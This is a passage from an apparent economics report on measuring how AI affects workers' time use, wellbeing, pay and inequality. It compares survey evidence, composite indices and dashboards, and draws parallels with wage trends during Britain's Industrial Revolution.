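Time at work can also get better or worse without changing in length, and an ordinary diary would miss this. Suh and Oh asked which tasks gave people a sense of achievement, and found that AI raised the share of time spent on such tasks in some occupations and lowered it in others.

### How both results could be true

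Both results would fit a longer workday with slightly more breaks, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose AI saves a translator an hour and a half a week on her usual tasks, and her agency then gives her three more hours of work. The Korean survey would record the saving because its questions are about particular tasks, while a diary would record a longer week. The diary could also miss the extra breaks, because 1.3 percent of an eight-hour day is about six minutes, probably spread over pauses that people wouldn't mention to an interviewer.

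The American test also covers the first year after ChatGPT's release, while the Korean survey took place two years later, when AI tools were better and people had more practice using them. Bargaining power may matter too. Suh and Oh suggest that workers keep the time they save because their output targets stay fixed. An employer who could easily replace these workers might raise the targets.

AI can also save time at home. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) examines households' internet browsing and finds that those that adopt ChatGPT spend less time on search and news sites and more on gaming sites. The paper attributes this to people finishing online chores faster and using the time for leisure. A person could work longer but finish errands faster, and only a record of the whole day would show whether she had more free time.

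To settle the question, researchers would need diaries from the same people before and after they started using AI, and a record of how they used it. If employers assigned access by lottery, differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't would not skew the comparison.

### When more leisure is a loss

Even a perfect measure of leisure would be hard to interpret, because leisure rises both when people choose to work less and when they lose their jobs. Suppose three of the nine workers in the ten-household economy lose their jobs. Each spends 20 of the freed hours a week on leisure and the other 20 on chores, sleep and looking for work. The remaining six each work three more hours a week and have three fewer hours of leisure. Average leisure among the nine rises by 4.7 hours a week, although none of them chose the change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics average for 2025,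 5.16 hours of leisure and sports a day, also combines people with and without jobs.

Jiang and colleagues mention two earlier findings with the same ambiguity. The least educated American adults had the largest increases in leisure, and young men reduced their paid work more than any other group while they spent more time on video games. These men's diaries would look the same whether better games drew them away from work or poor job prospects left them with time to fill.

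A survey therefore has to record at least employment status alongside the diary. Because employers can cut workers' hours without dismissing them, it also has to ask whether people want more hours at their current pay. This question distinguishes someone who chose to go from 40 to 32 hours from someone whose employer cut her shifts. The answers can still mislead, because a worker may want more hours because her hourly pay has fallen, and someone who has given up on finding a job may say she doesn't want one. Household income, including benefits, helps to show whether people can afford their free time. Wellbeing surveys are needed to find out whether people without jobs enjoy it.

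A survey should also record who people spend their time with. Cowan and Jones (2025), in *Social Substitution?*, studied Americans whose jobs became easier to do from home. Compared with other workers, these workers spent 32 more minutes a day on activities entirely alone and 38 fewer minutes on activities with anyone from outside their household. They replaced almost none of the lost contact with colleagues by seeing other people. Someone who lost her job to AI would lose the same daily contact, and a rise in her leisure hours would not reveal that loss.

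The time Americans spend socializing has already fallen, from 41 minutes a day in 2015 to 35 in 2025, while time on games and leisure computing has risen from 25 to 37 minutes. The US survey records who was physically present, so an evening of online conversation with a friend and an evening with a chatbot would both count as time alone. British diaries also record how much people enjoyed each activity. *The Changing Nature of Work*, which uses them, finds that remote workers do less paid work than people on site and commute over an hour less a day, but enjoy their work less while doing it.

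### The shrinking American survey

The American survey is becoming less able to detect such changes. It interviewed about 6,100 people in 2025, down from about 7,700 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Technical Note*. This drop of about a fifth widens margins of error by about 12 percent. The government shutdown explains part of the drop. The bureau's *Federal Government Shutdown* reports that no diaries exist for September 30 to November 11, 2025, and that response rates were low among people the shutdown affected.

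Response rates for the American Time Use Survey were already falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS 1220-0175 Supporting Statement B* gives an expected rate of 45.1 percent, based on 2016–18 data, and a later Bureau statement gives 35.7 percent, based on 2021–23 data. If overworked people are the least likely to spare time for an interview, the survey will understate long hours.

With 6,100 diaries a year, an occupation would need to account for about one in 80 respondents to reach the minimum of 77. Translators would fall far short, so researchers have to combine many years or compare broad groups of occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish the 2025 figures until June 2026, almost 18 months after the first of those diaries, and it warns against using the survey to follow current employment trends. When commenters asked for a larger sample and new questions, the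 Bureau replied that its budget allowed only temporary sets of questions.

One such set would ask diary respondents whether they use AI tools and for which tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments on the plan in July 2026, and the questions would run for two years from January 2027. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes the notice, which says that no federal survey yet links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities. With the answers, researchers could compare AI users with non-users in similar jobs instead of relying on exposure scores, but they could not follow the same people over time.

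## Wellbeing surveys

A diary can show that a person who lost her job has free afternoons, but it usually can't show whether she enjoys them or thinks her life is going worse. Researchers can ask her, though her answer may depend on which question they ask.

### Four kinds of question

The best-known question is about life satisfaction. In a March 2026 U.S. government survey, analyzed in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026), people rated their satisfaction with "life as a whole these days" from 0 to 10. To answer, people have to compare their lives with some standard, such as their own past, their friends' lives or what they once hoped for, so the rating can fall when someone loses status or purpose, even if her days are pleasant.

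Questions about experienced wellbeing leave less room for such comparisons. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel at that moment. In the cheaper day reconstruction method, people fill in a time diary for the previous day and then rate how they felt during each activity.

Mental health scales measure symptoms. In the U.S. survey, people report how often in the past two weeks they felt nervous, could not stop worrying, had little interest in things or felt depressed. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 6 or more counts as moderate to severe distress. Such a cutoff helps identify people who may be ill, but the share of people in distress does not reflect milder harm, such as a rise in a worker's score from 1 to 5.

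Some surveys also ask about worry. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed German households since 1984, asks people whether they are very concerned, somewhat concerned or not concerned about their job security and their own economic situation. Of the four kinds of question, this one comes closest to measuring a loss of security.

### Dissatisfied with life, content with the day

These measures differ most clearly among unemployed people. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region in 2008. Each person reconstructed the previous day and rated four positive and four negative feelings, such as "happy" and "stressed", from 0 to 10 for every activity. Net affect is the average positive rating minus the average negative one. The daily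 average weights each activity's net affect by its share of waking time, so someone who spends ten hours at 3 and six hours at 7 averages 4.5.

| Measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Net affect over the day | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Share of waking time when the strongest feeling was negative | 15% | 17% |
| Satisfaction with activities over the day (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 7.0 |

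Only the difference in life satisfaction is statistically significant.

The unemployed had lower net affect than the employed in almost every activity, for example 4.4 against 5.3 while watching television. If the employed had kept their schedules but felt as the unemployed did outside work, their daily average would have fallen by 0.45 points. However, the employed spent almost six hours a day at work, where their net affect was 2.7, lower than in any other activity. The unemployed used that time for other activities and spent nearly twice as long with friends and family. This difference in schedules raised their average by 0.46 points, which offset their lower affect during activities.

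Sunday data can help test this explanation because most employees are free then. Net affect on weekdays was 4.0 for the employed and 4.1 for the unemployed, while on Sundays it was 5.6 and 4.7.

The sample limits how far the result applies. Only about 15 percent of the unemployed people whom interviewers approached took part, and the most unhappy may have been the most likely to refuse. All the participants had been out of work for at least a year, which gave them time to settle into a routine. People who lost their jobs more recently may have much worse days.

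Later studies disagree about the mood of unemployed people. Krueger (2012), in *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment*, reports that unemployed Americans were sadder than employed ones over an average day and became significantly less sad when they found work. Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Replication*, reexamined the American data behind two conflicting studies and found that the result depended on how researchers defined unemployment and which measure of feeling they chose. The unemployed appeared sadder and more often in pain. Other diary studies have found that unemployed people enjoy their days more than employed people do.

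Comparing people who have jobs with people who don't also can't show what losing a job does to someone. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, therefore sent monthly surveys to the same Germans at high risk of losing their jobs, and compared those who became unemployed with similar people who stayed employed. Among people affected by mass layoffs or plant closures, life satisfaction fell by 4.7 points out of 100 between the last month in work and the first month without it. Mood and sense of meaning did not change significantly, but the estimates for mood were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

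A drop of 4.7 points out of 100 is about half a point on a 0-to-10 scale, far less than the 2.5-point gap in the earlier study. One reason is that life satisfaction often falls before people lose their jobs, when they see the loss coming. A survey that compared only the months before and after a layoff would miss much of the harm.

### Job loss hurts more than lost income

*Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed working-age German men over time, comparing each man with himself, and found that unemployment itself reduced satisfaction much more than the loss of income did. In another paper, *Unemployment*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann attributed only 7 to 15 percent of the total effect to lost income.

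People who are unhappy at work may be more likely to quit, so lower life satisfaction among unemployed people doesn't by itself show that unemployment caused it. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes how other researchers avoided this problem by studying workers whose companies had closed, and still found that unemployment lowers life satisfaction.

The interviews by Knabe and colleagues suggest that money plays a larger role than in the Winkelmanns' work. Household income averaged €888 a month for the unemployed group and €2,974 for the employed group, and their statistical model implies that this gap lowered the unemployed group's life satisfaction by about 0.7 points. Unemployment was associated with a further drop of 1.25 points after adjusting for income, health, education and age. Money would then explain a little over a third of the combined effect. The share may be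 higher here because the unemployed people had lived on welfare benefits for at least a year, and because the model compares different people rather than the same people over time.

The same model roughly predicts how life satisfaction would change in the ten-household economy. Each worker's real income, measured by the fixed basket, falls by 5.9 percent, which would lower their life satisfaction by about 0.04 points. The owner's real income roughly doubles, which would raise the owner's life satisfaction by about 0.45 points. Average life satisfaction across all ten households would rise by 0.01 points, even though nine of them lost real income.

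Now suppose that three of the nine workers lose their jobs, a benefit replaces their whole income, and nothing changes for anyone else. Nobody is materially worse off, but the three would each report a life satisfaction about 1.25 points lower, and the average would fall by almost 0.4. These figures come from one small sample, and a pay cut may lower life satisfaction more than an equal income gap between two people would suggest. Even so, life satisfaction is probably a much better indicator of lost jobs than of lower pay.

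### Do people get used to it?

People adapt to many changes. Knabe and colleagues cite an estimate that rising expectations offset two thirds of the initial benefit of a higher income. If expectations also fell after a pay cut, life satisfaction would recover while the family was still cutting back on food, and the survey results would be falsely reassuring.

People adapt much less to unemployment. The British research center What Works Wellbeing's *unemployment, (re)employment and wellbeing* (2017) concludes that people do not adapt to it, that longer spells do more damage, and that the harm extends to spouses. *Unemployment alters the set-point for life satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) found that, over 15 years, people's life satisfaction fell sharply when they lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average did not return to its earlier level, even after they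 found work again.

*The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* describes 355 East Germans who were 23 in 1996, when half of them had already been unemployed. Only 2 percent were unemployed in 2016, but those who had ever been unemployed were still less satisfied with their lives than those who never had been. This comparison can't rule out that people who were already less satisfied were more likely to lose their jobs.

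*Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2025) found that unemployment reduced life satisfaction most among people who did not expect to find another job. Workers whose occupation AI has taken over may well be in this group.

Wellbeing scores can recover after a fall because people feel better or because they expect less from life. A translator who rates her life 7 before a layoff, 5 after it and 6 a year later may feel better than she did just after the layoff. Or she may feel the same but give a higher rating because she now expects less.

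Lawes and colleagues (2022) checked whether people used the scales in the same way before and after losing their jobs. Their measure of life satisfaction combines several questions, and a change in the answers to one relative to the others could mean that people had started to interpret it differently. They found no sign of this for life satisfaction, but they did for two of the mood measures. This check can't detect a change that affects all the questions equally, such as lower standards for a good life.

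Measures of mood have a similar problem. Net affect depends on whether someone uses the whole scale or only the middle of it. The share of time when a person's strongest feeling is negative avoids this because it uses only the order of the ratings, but it depends on which feelings the researchers list. Knabe and colleagues explain that replacing "happy" with "ecstatic" would lower the positive ratings and make more of the day count as unpleasant, even if nobody's feelings had changed.

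### German workers before ChatGPT

*Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023) studies AI directly, using German Socio-Economic Panel data on about 16,000 workers between 2000 and 2020. In 2020, respondents reported how often they worked with systems that process language, images, text or other information. The paper uses their answers to calculate how common such systems were in each occupation and divides occupations into high and low exposure. It classifies workers by their first occupation on record, so that changing jobs because of AI would not change their group. It compares the two groups before and after 2015, when German firms began to adopt AI more quickly.

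The two groups had similar trends until 2015. Afterwards, life satisfaction among exposed workers fell by 0.04 standard deviations relative to the others, which is about 13 percent of the effect of unemployment in the same data. Job satisfaction fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Exposed workers were 14 percent more likely to be very concerned about their job security and 17 percent more likely to be very concerned about their finances. The study found no effect on anxiety, depression or general mental health.

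It is hard to attribute the whole decline to AI at work. The study classifies 62 percent of workers as highly exposed, but only 6 percent of German firms used AI in 2019 and 10 percent in 2021. Large firms probably adopted it first, so the share of workers in firms that used AI may have been higher. If a quarter of the exposed workers had AI at their workplace, and only they became less satisfied, their satisfaction would have fallen by 0.16 standard deviations, about half the effect of losing a job. That seems too large an effect for the AI tools of the time. Either the fear of AI spread to people who had not yet encountered it, or something else affected the same occupations. The data include 2020, when the pandemic changed office work and manual work differently.

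The published version, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025), instead found no evidence of a sizeable negative effect on wellbeing or mental health in the same survey and years. If anything, workers' health and their satisfaction with it improved, possibly because jobs became less physically demanding.

The two versions also use the same methods for comparing exposed and unexposed workers. The published abstract refers to "a measure of occupational exposure to AI" and no longer mentions workers' first occupations, so the researchers may have measured exposure differently. The abstract doesn't explain the change. Part of the difference may be wording, since a fall of 0.04 standard deviations was never sizeable. Slightly different research choices can easily make an effect this small disappear, so neither version is strong evidence that AI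 harmed or spared German workers. The data in both versions end two years before ChatGPT's release.

### Evidence since ChatGPT

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees, about 9 percent of whom used AI in their own work. The users' job satisfaction was 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than that of employees in workplaces without AI. Adjusting for occupation, education, health and other characteristics reduced the difference to 0.05 points, which is not statistically significant. AI users reported more enthusiasm and energy at work, even after the adjustment.

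Bather and colleagues studied 6,238 employed Americans in March 2026, when 52 percent used AI at work. People who used it for more tasks were more satisfied with their lives, even after adjusting for income, education, occupation and remote work. They were also more likely to feel lonely, but the study found no clear link between AI use and psychological distress. People who ask a chatbot for help may talk less to their colleagues, which could explain the loneliness, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots more.

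These results can't show that AI made workers more satisfied. Among AI users, 42 percent lived in households with an income of at least $150,000, compared with 17 percent of other workers. The statistical adjustment should remove much of that difference, but employers may also give AI tools to people whose careers are already going well. The study also excluded everyone without a job, so average satisfaction could rise when workers lose their jobs, just as average wages can.

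*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, by contrast, reports that exposure to AI at work was associated with slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security in a survey of more than 8,000 EU employees. Its definition of exposure includes software that assigns tasks and tracks workers, while the American study counted tasks that people did with AI's help. A worker who chooses to draft emails with a chatbot could have a quite different experience of AI from one whose shifts are set by an algorithm.

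### When a minority is badly hurt

If 5 percent of people lose one point of life satisfaction and everyone else's stays the same, the national average falls by 0.05 points. Five percent of employed Americans is about 7.6 million people.

Surveys rarely detect a fall in average life satisfaction as small as about 0.05 points. Individual answers typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If a survey interviews a fresh random sample of 1,000 people each year, the margin of error for the change between two years is about 0.18 points. With 10,000 people, it is 0.055 points, slightly more than the fall. Each survey would need about 25,000 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

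Real surveys are less precise than these calculations suggest. In the American survey, average life satisfaction was 6.9 with a standard error of 0.1, so its margin of error is about 0.2 points, four times the fall. A simple random sample of the same size would have a standard error of only about 0.025. One reason for the difference is that people with no more than a high school education made up 12 percent of respondents but 34 percent of employed adults, so each of their answers counts for several people, which makes the average less stable. The average would have to change by about 0.28 points between two such surveys to be distinguishable from sampling error, equivalent to more than a quarter of the population losing a full point.

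Following the same people and looking at one occupation works much better. Suppose a panel of 10,000 workers includes 100 translators, and answers in successive years have a correlation of 0.6. The margin of error for the translators' average change is then about 0.35 points, compared with about 0.55 points for fresh samples with 100 translators each. A one-point fall would be obvious, and even the half-point fall that followed German mass layoffs would probably be detectable. The panel must keep classifying people by the job they held at the start, as the German study did, or the translators who were hurt most would drop out of the group.

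### Worry before any loss

Survey scores can also fall because of what people read about AI. In the 2023 version of the German study, workers exposed to AI became more worried, although earlier research had found no harm to employment or pay. As a sign of material loss, this might be a false alarm, but worry itself can reduce wellbeing as much as losing a job. Lawes and colleagues cite evidence that unemployed people with good job prospects are more satisfied with their lives than employed people who think they are likely to lose their jobs.

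The share of Finnish workers who thought that technology might soon replace their work was almost the same before and after ChatGPT arrived, at 7.9 percent in 2018 and 7.8 percent in 2023. The survey moved from in-person interviews to online responses between those years, which might have affected the answers. In 2023, this fear was more common in workplaces that used AI. It was 15.5 percent among workers who used AI at work, 13 percent among those whose colleagues used it, and 5.4 percent where nobody did. Since news about AI reaches all three groups, these differences suggest that people were responding partly to what they saw at work.

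Bryson and colleagues followed the 2018 respondents through 2023 and found that those who feared replacement were generally no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or become unemployed. The exception was 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when they were more likely to become unemployed. Only about 300 people in the sample had this fear, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, and it ended before AI tools were common in Finnish workplaces.

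The order of questions can also make people seem unhappier than they are. If a survey asks about AI and job security first, people may give those worries more weight when they rate their lives. Asking about life satisfaction first avoids this. If a well-publicized round of layoffs happens during a survey, researchers can use the interview dates to compare answers from the weeks before and after the news. A fall in life satisfaction that appears in every occupation and fades within a month is probably a reaction to the news, while one that persists in occupations exposed to AI is more likely to reflect a lasting loss.

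## Indices that combine several measures

After AI arrives in the ten-household economy, real output is 34 percent higher and each worker's pay buys 5.9 percent less of the old basket, while average life satisfaction would barely change. A government that wants to know whether the country is better off has to weigh these results against each other. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, argues that officials do this even if they never write the weights down. If a minister makes consistent choices between jobs, health and output, those choices imply a ranking, which a single number could represent. Publishing the number lets other people see the weights and dispute them.

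### What goes in, and whose dollar counts for more

Anyone who builds an index has to choose which measures to include and how much weight to give each one. The UN's Human Development Index puts income, education and life expectancy on scales from zero to one and averages them with equal weights. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weights easy to communicate but essentially arbitrary. Analysts can instead derive weights from statistical patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgments. They can ask experts or the public, but the answers depend on the wording and on who takes part. They can also estimate what people would give up for better health or more free time, which is hard to measure.

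An index also needs a rule for adding up people. Average income counts every dollar equally, whoever receives it. Fleurbaey gives a more general formula:

W = ((1/n) × Σ u^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ))

Here u is each household's income, n is the number of households, and ρ (rho) sets how much priority poorer households get. If every household had income W, the outcome would be as good as the actual distribution. With ρ at zero, W is the ordinary average. As ρ approaches one, an extra dollar counts in inverse proportion to income, so a dollar for a worker on $50,000 counts five times as much as a dollar for the owner on $250,000. With ρ at two, it counts 25 times as much.

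### The Gini coefficient

The simplest inequality-adjusted measure is average income × (1 − the Gini coefficient). The Gini coefficient runs from zero, when all households have the same income, towards one, when a single household has everything. It equals half the average income gap between two randomly chosen households, divided by average income.

If two households are picked at random from the ten-household economy, and the same one can be picked twice, the chance of getting one worker and the owner is 18 percent. Before AI, their incomes are $200,000 apart, so the average gap over all picks is $36,000. Half of that is $18,000, and dividing by the average income of $70,000 gives a Gini of 0.26. After AI, the gap between worker and owner is $400,000 and the average income is $80,000, so the same calculation gives a Gini of 0.45.

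Adjusted income therefore falls from $52,000 to $44,000. Prices have fallen by 15 percent, as measured by the fixed basket, so the $44,000 is worth $51,765 at the old prices. The measure is almost unchanged, although nine of the ten households can no longer afford what they used to buy.

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives a second definition of adjusted income that explains why. It is the average of the lower of two incomes picked at random, where the same household can be picked twice. Among the ten households, the lower income is the owner's only when both picks land on the owner, which happens 1 percent of the time. Adjusted income is therefore 99 percent of a worker's income plus 1 percent of the owner's. In real terms, each worker loses about $2,900 and the owner gains about $268,000, so 1 percent of the owner's gain nearly cancels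 99 percent of a worker's loss.

Other weights give quite different results, even with the same incomes and prices:

| How the measure adds up households | Value of a worker's dollar relative to the owner's, before AI | Change in real adjusted income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (ρ = 0) | 1 | up 34% |
| ρ = 1 | 5 | up 1.8% |
| One minus the Gini | 11 | down 0.5% |
| ρ = 2 | 25 | down 4.8% |
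| Only the poorest household counts | no limit | down 5.9% |

The result changes from a gain to a loss when ρ is about 1.15. No statistic can determine the right ρ, which depends on how much a gain for rich people should offset a loss for poorer ones. The choice of price index matters even more. If households value cheap AI services as highly as an elasticity of substitution of one implies, the Gini-adjusted measure rises by 48 percent.

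### A proposal to monitor AI automation

*GAGI*, a June 2026 proposal by the independent researcher Sivasathivel Kandasamy, would use a version of this measure to monitor the effects of AI automation. Its formula is

GAGI = (1 − Gini) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer price index

with the result divided by its 2010 value. A figure below one means that inequality-adjusted prosperity has fallen since 2010. Statistical agencies publish all three inputs every year, so anyone can check the calculation. Kandasamy applies it to the G7 economies and finds that GDP per person has grown faster than GAGI in all seven, with a gap that has widened since 2022 and is largest in the United States.

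However, the formula removes inflation twice. GDP per person is already in constant 2015 dollars before Kandasamy divides it by consumer prices. He argues that the two price adjustments cover different goods, since GDP includes exports and machinery while consumer prices include imports. That would justify using consumer prices instead of GDP prices, but not using both. If prices rose by 3 percent a year while real incomes and inequality stayed the same, GAGI would falsely indicate harm by falling about 3 percent a year.

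This probably explains most of the American gap. The U.S. Gini rose from 0.400 to 0.418 over the period, which lowers GAGI by 3 percent. Consumer prices rose by 24.6 percent between January 2019 and March 2026 alone, which lowers it by about 20 percent. The gap widened after 2022, when inflation was high, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects. Kandasamy acknowledges that he has not yet tested a version that adjusts for prices only once.

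His projections to 2035 have the same problem. In the business-as-usual scenario, the assumed inflation of 3 percent a year cuts GAGI by about 26 percent over ten years, while the assumed rise in inequality cuts it by only 2 to 3 percent.

In the ten-household economy, prices fall, so the error has the opposite effect. Adjusting the $44,000 for prices twice gives $60,900, so GAGI would rise by 17 percent, which would be falsely reassuring.

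### Putting leisure and long life into one number

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2016, combine consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. They imagine someone who will live a whole life in a country without knowing in advance whether they will be rich or poor, how much they will work, or when they will die. They then ask what share of American consumption, λ (lambda), would make this person equally happy to live in the United States or in another country. In its simple form, the answer is

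ln λ = ln(c/c*) + (v − v*) − ½(σ² − σ*²) + U × (e − e*)/e*

Asterisks mark American values. Average consumption is c, the value of leisure is v, life expectancy is e, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption, which measures inequality. U, the value of a year of life in the other country, equals a constant plus ln c + v − ½σ², so it rises with consumption and the value of leisure and falls with inequality.

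French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure in 2005. A more detailed version of the formula, which uses household surveys and also counts inequality in working hours, raises France to 92 percent.

| | France | United States | Factor applied to France's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 80.1 years | 77.4 years | 1.17 |
| Consumption as a share of income | 79% | 90% | 0.86 |
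| Yearly hours of work per person | 535 | 877 | 1.09 |
| Inequality of consumption (σ) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1.11 |
| Inequality of hours (standard deviation) | 747 | 1,091 | 1.13 |

Across the 13 countries with survey data, the index and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, but they typically differ by about 35 percent for any one country. This difference depends on the assumed value of life. Jones and Klenow set the constant in U so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. With $5 million, the typical difference falls to 30 percent, and with $7 million it rises to 40 percent. Giving more weight to inequality can raise it to 45 percent. The value of leisure, which they infer from how much prime-age Americans choose to work at their after-tax pay, has much less effect.

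### If AI cut pay, added leisure and improved health

Suppose a country starts with the American figures in the table. AI then lowers everyone's consumption by 5.9 percent, cuts yearly work per person from 877 to 777 hours, and raises life expectancy by one year. In the simple formula, the extra leisure is worth about 3.5 percent of consumption and the extra year of life about 6 percent. The index therefore rises by about 3 percent, even though everyone can buy less.

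Many people might accept that exchange, but a longer life doesn't help a family pay this month's rent, and AI may not be the reason people live longer. In the United States, rising life expectancy added about 0.9 percentage points a year to the index's growth between 1984 and 2006. A similar trend could hide a fall in consumption of almost 1 percent a year. The formula also uses one life expectancy for the whole country, so it would not show whether the people who lost pay were the ones living longer.

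The index is even less reliable when the extra leisure comes from unemployment. If someone who works 2,000 hours a year loses her job, the formula adds so much leisure that it counts her as worse off only if her consumption falls by more than 56 percent. Wellbeing surveys suggest that a smaller fall can leave her worse off, because unemployment itself lowers life satisfaction.

The index also can't measure insecurity. The imagined person knows only the odds of being rich or poor in each year, so the index has the same value whether some people stay poor for life or everyone takes turns being poor.

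In *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016), Jones and Klenow warn that their index captures transitions poorly. It treats one year's conditions as if they would last a lifetime, with consumption growing at a steady rate. It would therefore make a temporary pay cut look permanent and understate a long decline that had only just begun. They also assume that everyone has the same preferences. The index measures how long people live but not how healthy they are, so it would miss the benefit if AI mainly relieved chronic pain.

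### Dashboards and how people use them

The alternative is to publish the measures side by side. In 2009, the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi Commission recommended judging material wellbeing by household income and consumption instead of production, along with wealth and the distribution of all three. As Fleurbaey recounts, the commission held that measuring quality of life requires several indicators, but admitted that dashboards lack "the powerful attraction of a single headline figure". It asked statistical offices to publish the data others would need to build different indices.

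A dashboard's main advantage is that it shows where the harm is. In the ten-household economy, the Gini-adjusted measure barely moves because the inequality adjustment lowers it by 26 percent, which nearly cancels the 34 percent rise in average real income. A government that saw only this measure would see no reason to act, but if it also saw workers' real pay and the owner's income, it would know who had lost and roughly how much a transfer would cost.

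But a dashboard also lets each side pick the number that suits it. In the same economy, a government could cite the 34 percent rise in output, a trade union the 24 percent fall in pay relative to the price of essentials, and an AI company the 40 percent rise in real wages under a generous price index. All three figures would be correct. Hot or Cool Institute's *We don't want to leave the Beyond GDP agenda to the experts* makes this complaint about Britain's official wellbeing dashboard, which had 44 indicators at the time. Summarizing it meant either cherry-picking or counting how many indicators had gone up and down. The institute proposes three to six headline indicators, chosen with the public's help.

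People can also choose an index that gives the result they want. Someone can get good news about the ten households by setting ρ at one, or bad news by setting it at two. The advantage of an index is that an agency can fix ρ before it knows the results and then has to keep it.

Fleurbaey proposes publishing several indices, each with its own breakdown, because people disagree about what a good society is. His four main schools of thought would judge the ten households differently:

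- Egalitarians look at the worst-off, whose real income falls by 5.9 percent.
- Utilitarians could use average life satisfaction, which would rise by about 0.01 points.
- Libertarians, in his simple version, compare income after taxes and transfers with income from the market. Nothing changes for them, because the example has no taxes or transfers.
- Meritocrats compare people from different backgrounds. They would see a loss for the workers if the owner inherited the capital, but a 34 percent gain if everyone had started with the same chance of becoming the owner.

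The United Nations (2026) reports that governments and other contributors remain divided: some want no headline number, others want a few, and others want one composite index. Member states are now preparing to negotiate a General Assembly resolution on measures beyond GDP. Mexico has matched national data to 21 of the expert group's 31 indicators, and Britain tracks 59 wellbeing indicators of its own. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe a European Commission pilot that combines two layers of indicators with a set of summary indices.

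The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP considered an option close to the Gini-adjusted measure that starts from household disposable income, which counts taxes and transfers. Counting transfers would matter in the ten-household economy. If the owner paid each worker the $2,500 needed to buy the old basket, adjusted income would be 4.6 percent higher than before AI instead of 0.5 percent lower. A broader version would also reduce a country's score for poor health or pollution, but economists have not yet estimated how much people care about some of these things.

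Other proposals would keep GDP in the headline number. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a new index of living standards, which the World Economic Forum (2026) describes as measuring the material conditions of the median household. In the ten-household economy, the median household is a worker's. If its 5.9 percent loss and the 34 percent rise in output counted equally, the combined figure would rise by about 14 percent.

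Any index that adds gains and losses together can hide a serious loss behind a large enough gain. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, therefore argues that no gain should make up for some losses once they pass a critical threshold. An index could apply this idea by separately reporting how many households can't afford a fixed set of essentials. Using the workers' old set of essentials, the count in the ten-household economy would rise from zero to nine, however much the owner gained. Someone would still have to decide what belongs in the set, and a household that could live decently on a little less would count as harmed.

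## Past transitions in which the indicators disagreed

Output has outgrown pay before. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, machines began to do work people had done by hand, and after 1990 Chinese factories took over work from American ones. Economists have since reconstructed many of the statistics for these periods, so we can check what each indicator showed and how long it took to become available.

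### Engels' pause

In 1845, the socialist writer Friedrich Engels accused England's industrialists of growing rich on "the misery of the mass of wage earners". *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares this charge with national figures. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and the average real wage by 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

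Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital. The new machines and the towns around them required far more capital than Britain had, so the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late 18th century to over 20 percent in the middle of the 19th. In his model, machines and workers are poor substitutes, so the owners of scarce capital take a larger share of income. They saved part of their profits, and by about 1850 investment had caught up with the technology, which allowed wages to grow with output. In a simulation without population growth, the pause in wage growth almost disappears because investors have fewer new workers to equip.

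On these figures, the average worker suffered no material loss, since pay bought slightly more in 1840 than in 1780. Workers mainly missed out on decades of growth. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before the average real wage began to rise.

### How the price index changed the story

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects Allen's figure of 46 percent to 39 percent and lists rival estimates of real pay over the same 60 years.

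| Estimate | Growth in real pay, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Feinstein estimated that pay grew less than a third as much as output per worker, while Clark estimated that it grew more. Clark's higher estimate comes mainly from a new consumer price index, so in *Pessimism preserved* (2007) Allen rebuilt the index from what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier estimated that blue-collar workers' real wages doubled between 1819 and 1851, according to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, but even they found slow growth from 1781 to 1819.

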